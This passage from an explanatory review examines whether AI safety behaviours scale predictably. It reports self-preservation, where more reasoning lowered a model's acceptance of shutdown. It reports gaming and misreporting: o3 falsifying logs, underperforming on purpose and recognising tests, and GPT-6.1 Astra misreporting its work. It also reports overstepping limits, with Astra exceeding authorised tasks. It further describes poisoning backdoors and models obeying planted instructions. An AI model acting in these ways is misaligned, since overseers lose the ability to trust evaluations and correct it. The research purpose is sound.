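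Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. These documents created a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Including three random seeds and some runs that varied the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models.

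At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.1 per cent, the number of documents would have risen from about 7,000 for the smallest model to about 155,000 for the largest.

The result can be written as a power law, with the number of documents needed proportional to D^x, where D is the amount of training data. The percentage assumption means x = 1, and a constant number means x = 0. The experiment tested only three numbers of documents, so it places the threshold between 100 and 250 at each size. The threshold could therefore change by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grows by a factor of 22, so any x between about −0.3 and 0.3 fits the results. This refutes the percentage assumption but does not establish that the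 number is exactly constant. Even with x = 0.3, though, a hundred times more data would require only about four times as many documents.

Souly and colleagues also fitted equations to smaller experiments in which they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate with k poisoned examples among n was

Success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

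The equation predicts that an 80 per cent success rate takes about 32 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 37 among 100,000. In the experiments it took between 50 and 90, so the published constants capture the trend better than the actual number. The team found the equation through a computer search over many candidates and warned that slightly different data or a different set of permitted operations could produce another. They call these results trends, not laws. They did not forecast how many poisoned examples it would take for a model larger than 13 billion parameters, but anyone who trains one could now check.

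### Forecasts registered before the test

A search up to October 2026 found no study that fitted a curve to a safety measure on smaller models, published a numerical prediction for a larger model, and then tested the larger model. Marin had done this for loss with Delphi by May 2026.

The nearest equivalent is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which reports preregistered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT conversations, by category of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. The paper also predicts these rates from a straight line fitted, on logarithmic axes, to test results and real rates for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. Both methods used tests of the finished model before release to predict its behaviour afterwards.

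This study was unusually careful in choosing a baseline forecast and defining failure. One preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This is the right baseline, because being off by a factor of 5 would be a poor result for a behaviour whose rate barely changes between releases. Another hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at or above about 0.003 per cent of traffic. Finding a single such behaviour could refute this.

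*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted, before any training took place, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure. A statistical model combined several signals, including how common the failure was in weaker models, into a probability. The forecasts were significantly better than chance, but they were directional, and by Meehl's standard correctly predicting an increase is much weaker evidence than correctly predicting a rate.

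*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, does put model size on the horizontal axis. Canale asked how much effort it takes to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard and fitted B = a·N^α, where B is the effort and N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. He registered the method of analysis beforehand, but not a value for the exponent.

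Canale's first study used public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters to withstand adversarial attacks. The compute needed to bring the attackers' success rate to 10 per cent or lower grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. When Canale left out the largest model, the fit predicted its compute within the 95 per cent range, but this check could hardly have failed. The data scattered around the line by a typical factor of 1.8, so the range for a single new run extends at least threefold in either direction, while doubling the model's size multiplies the predicted compute by only 1.5. The number of training rounds also fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which Canale thinks probably made the exponent too low.

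He then ran his own training on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using one recipe. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated preferences for things like power and survival. At these exponents, a model 100 times larger needs about 0.8 times the compute to correct false answers and 9 times the compute to correct stated preferences. The exponent for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify under the registered rule. The result for a planted backdoor was also unclear.

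Canale also proved that such fits can dangerously underestimate the effort at larger sizes. If the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing part may be too small to notice in small models. Suppose the effort is N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.2, with N in multiples of the smallest model. Between N = 1 and N = 100 the total rises from 1.01 to 12.5, and a power law through those points has an exponent of 0.55. At N = 10,000 it predicts 155, but the true total is 731, nearly five times as much. In his own runs, the slopes for false answers and stated preferences rose towards 1 at the largest sizes, as they would with a sum of this kind. A fit can also overestimate the effort if some failures level off or disappear as models grow, and a sweep that ends before this happens won't show it.

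## Behaviours that reverse with scale or depend on the test

In Canale's example, the fit breaks down at larger sizes but still gets the direction right, since the effort keeps growing, only faster than predicted. Some behaviours improve over one range of model sizes and get worse over the next, or the other way round, so a curve fitted to small models can predict the wrong direction of change for larger ones. Safety tests add another difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use.

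### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks on which language models do worse as training compute grows. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a quirk of one model family. Training the models had taken between 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Hired workers answered a sample of each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

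The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prize, partly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would matter in practice. On most of the 11 tasks, performance fell with scale in the majority of model families. The results can't be used to estimate how common such declines are, because the entrants were looking for them.

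McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model prefers "fonder" |
| The model imitates mistakes in its training text | 1 | The model rejects a valid deduction that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" |
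| The worked examples in the prompt mislead | 2 | The model judges a bet by whether it paid off |

The last example comes from a task called hindsight neglect. The prompt contains ten bets, in which every sensible bet wins and every foolish one loses. The final question asks whether a man was right to take a bet that he won, though it had a 94 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 per cent chance of winning 5. The bet loses 46.70 dollars on average, so he was wrong to take it. Small models answered roughly at random. Larger ones followed the pattern in the examples, answered that the winning bet was a good one, and did worse than chance.

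### Trends that turned in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, a family of models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest had used about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the original contest results. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks, while it fell and then rose again on six and improved throughout on one.

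Extrapolating by a factor of 4.5 was therefore enough to reverse more than half the trends, whereas Marin's loss forecast for Delphi was accurate to within 0.2 per cent at a factor of 300. PaLM's different training recipe does not explain the result, because performance both fell and rose within the PaLM family. However, McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks.

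Performance on hindsight neglect reversed even more sharply with GPT-4, and OpenAI presented it as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 per cent with GPT-4, though they were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as the earlier models. GPT-4 also scored almost perfectly on the deduction task, but its base model did worse than every GPT-3 model on the task with altered quotations. Performance on both tasks had declined with scale among smaller models, so it was hard to tell from their scores which decline would reverse.

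Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In one task, the prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. The loss on the correct continuation improved up to about 10^21 operations, then got worse in every model family. The larger models had become good enough at following instructions that they followed the ones inside the sentences.

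Wei and colleagues suggested that the U-shape comes from a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. Suppose a question has two options. A model that can do the real task answers correctly, one that can do only the distractor always answers wrongly, and one that can do neither guesses. The abilities in the table are invented.

| Compute | Chance of managing the distractor | Chance of managing the real task | Accuracy |
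|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both abilities rise steadily, but accuracy falls to 12 per cent before it recovers. Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring performance on the distractor task separately would not settle whether it is correct, because being able to do that task might also help with the real one.

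Whether performance improves or worsens with scale depends on the prompt as well as the model and task. With one worked example in the prompt, the performance curves for all four tasks that had kept getting worse as models grew became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included the reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on the deduction task.

### Answers that get worse with longer reasoning

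Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can make it longer instead of training a larger model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probability puzzles, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as the reasoning grew longer.

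The team also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant puzzles in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest. This is weaker evidence that length lowers accuracy, because a model that has already made a mistake may produce a longer answer. Setting a reasoning budget in advance avoids that problem, and when the team did so, R1's accuracy did not fall in the same way.

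These declines depend on the task. Gema and colleagues found none on standard arithmetic tests and very little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The failures that come with larger models are therefore largely different from those that come with longer reasoning, and a curve for one can't be used to predict the other.

They also ran 15 tests of attitudes relevant to safety, and most of the results were flat or noisy. The clearest trend was in a test of whether the model minds being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 47 per cent of its answers, down from 60. OpenAI's o3 went from 72 to 76 per cent, and R1 stayed at about 71 or 72. The team picked this test for its clear trends, so the Sonnet 4 result shows that such a shift can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

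Training can remove this kind of decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer, and that ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. When the reward also covered reasoning quality, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 77 per cent.

### Sycophancy and test awareness across model sizes

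Sycophancy at first seemed to increase with model size. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them. Canale's inconclusive fit concerned the compute needed to train sycophancy away, so neither result gives a curve for forecasting how sycophantic the next model will be.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, grows with model size as a power law. The researchers studied 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They used probes, which are directions in a model's internal activations that separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5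 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The power law describes how the distance from 0.5 grew with model size, and the researchers said it could forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

That distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the power law cannot hold indefinitely. The team also used the best layer of each model, which may have slightly raised the results for larger models because they usually have more layers. It excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, whose awareness did not rise with size, because earlier work suggested that their training data contained benchmark questions.

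In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen again and tested more model sizes within a family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, a question on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
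| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Awareness falls steadily with size in Google's Gemma 2 and follows no simple trend in Qwen. With 400 prompts, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the larger drops are probably real. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. He used Gemma 2 and Chaudhary's team used Gemma 3, so awareness may well have risen with size in the models that team tested, but a universal power law is much harder to defend.

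The probe results also differ from the answers to the direct question. Between the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, the probe signal weakens while the answers improve. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares a probe with what six models wrote spontaneously. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction would give. Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations made it mention tests more often, so the two are connected, but one can't be inferred from the other.

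### A rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training

The best-known increase in test awareness came from training a single model further, without changing its size. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of o3 at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The 2 and 20.6 per cent figures show an increase, but they are not enough to forecast the rate after further training.

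OpenAI followed this up in March 2026 with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They define metagaming as any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. It increased over training even where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it. It also depended on incentives. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score will block its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Awareness rose in that scenario, but not in a version where a low score would block release.

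Later training, including safety training, changed the rates again, raising some and lowering others. The table compares o3 at the end of the reinforcement learning described above with the version OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
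| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had stopped metagaming or only that it had stopped writing it down. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and the researchers found these only after extensive reading. An automatic search for "test" would have undercounted the behaviour more and more as training went on.

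### What recognition does to a measured rate

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test measures a mixture of two rates:

Measured rate = (1 − a)·u + a·v

Here a is the share of test prompts that the model identifies as tests, u is its rate of bad behaviour on prompts it does not identify as tests, and v is its rate on those it does. In ordinary use, the rate of bad behaviour is close to u if the model rarely identifies prompts as tests. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns.

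Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test (u) and 1 per cent of the time when it does (v). If it recognises 2 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 9.8 per cent. At 20.6 per cent recognition the measured rate is 8.1 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 1.9 per cent. A developer who plotted these three results would see steady improvement, and could fit a curve that correctly forecast the next test result, while the rate for users stayed at 10 per cent. The measured rate alone can't reveal the problem, because a model with a true rate of 1.9 per cent that recognised no tests would score the same.

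Recognising a test may not always make a model look better. o3 often took misaligned actions while metagaming, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell why from its written reasoning. They note that a model may recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly what the graders reward. In that case v can be higher than u, and correcting the measured rate would require estimating all three quantities. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

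### Why loss is easier to forecast

Pretraining directly minimises the loss, so more compute lowers it unless something goes wrong. Pretraining does not directly optimise honesty or obedience. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model with a low loss has to predict people's reasoning mistakes and misinformation as well as their sound arguments, so better prediction can produce worse answers.

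Loss is also an average over a fixed body of text, so no single passage matters much. The average result of an alignment test depends heavily on which scenarios its designers chose. Across the two scenarios with complete figures in the o3 table, the average rate of misaligned actions fell from 48 to 6 per cent, although the rate in one of them rose sixfold.

Loss also has an agreed unit, which let Microsoft and OpenAI compare their base models directly. Evaluation awareness has no agreed unit, and probes, direct questions and models' spontaneous remarks give different measurements of it.

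Training after pretraining can change a model's behaviour, even though the base model's loss is already fixed. A forecast based on o3's rate of falsified logs before safety training would have been wrong by more than 90 percentage points.

Part of the difference between forecasting behaviour and forecasting loss is convention. Researchers could fix a set of scenarios, agree on a scoring rule and count safety training as part of the recipe. Loss forecasts also depend on fixed conventions, and a change of tokenizer can disrupt them. Gao's work on reward models also shows that a quantity nobody optimises directly can follow a smooth curve. But that curve rises and then falls, which direct optimisation normally prevents, so a forecaster has to predict where it turns as well as how steep it is.

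### Whether smoother measures would help

One reply is that alignment looks erratic because researchers count all-or-nothing events. They could instead measure the probability of a bad answer, which changes gradually even when the count stays at zero. The effect of scoring rules on benchmark jumps supports this, as do forecasts of rare harmful outputs, which use probabilities. OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4 relied on a similarly smooth average, although a larger model can occasionally do worse on a single problem.

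Performance can still reverse when the measure is smooth. The task with planted instructions used a smooth measure, the loss on the correct continuation, and performance still improved and then got worse. In the invented distractor example, a forecaster would have to measure the ability to do the real task separately from the ability to do the distractor. At 1 and 10 units of compute the real ability is zero, so results from those models don't help predict when it will appear. A nonzero probability of less than one in a million would be informative in principle, if anyone could measure it and knew which curve it followed.

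If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured probability of a behaviour is not a reliable estimate of its probability in ordinary use, however precise the measurement. Smoother measures reduce the noise of counting rare events and make forecasts plausible for behaviours that already vary steadily across small models. They do not help predict where a trend will reverse with scale, or correct for models recognising tests.

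### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

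The model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If that difficulty caused the failure, it resembles the planted-instruction task, where getting better at doing what the text asks made the result worse. This is a guess, since OpenAI had not yet investigated why the model regressed.

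None of these three reports gives GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the two evaluations or mentions a forecast of them. Because no number was predicted, the case is not a failed prediction in Meehl's sense. It does show that a developer can improve a model's abilities and learn only from tests of the finished model that its conduct has got worse. Even a purely directional forecast, that the new version would be no more deceptive than the old one, would have been wrong. Comparing the regression with an error in a loss forecast would require OpenAI to publish both versions' scores on the two evaluations and whatever it had expected before training.
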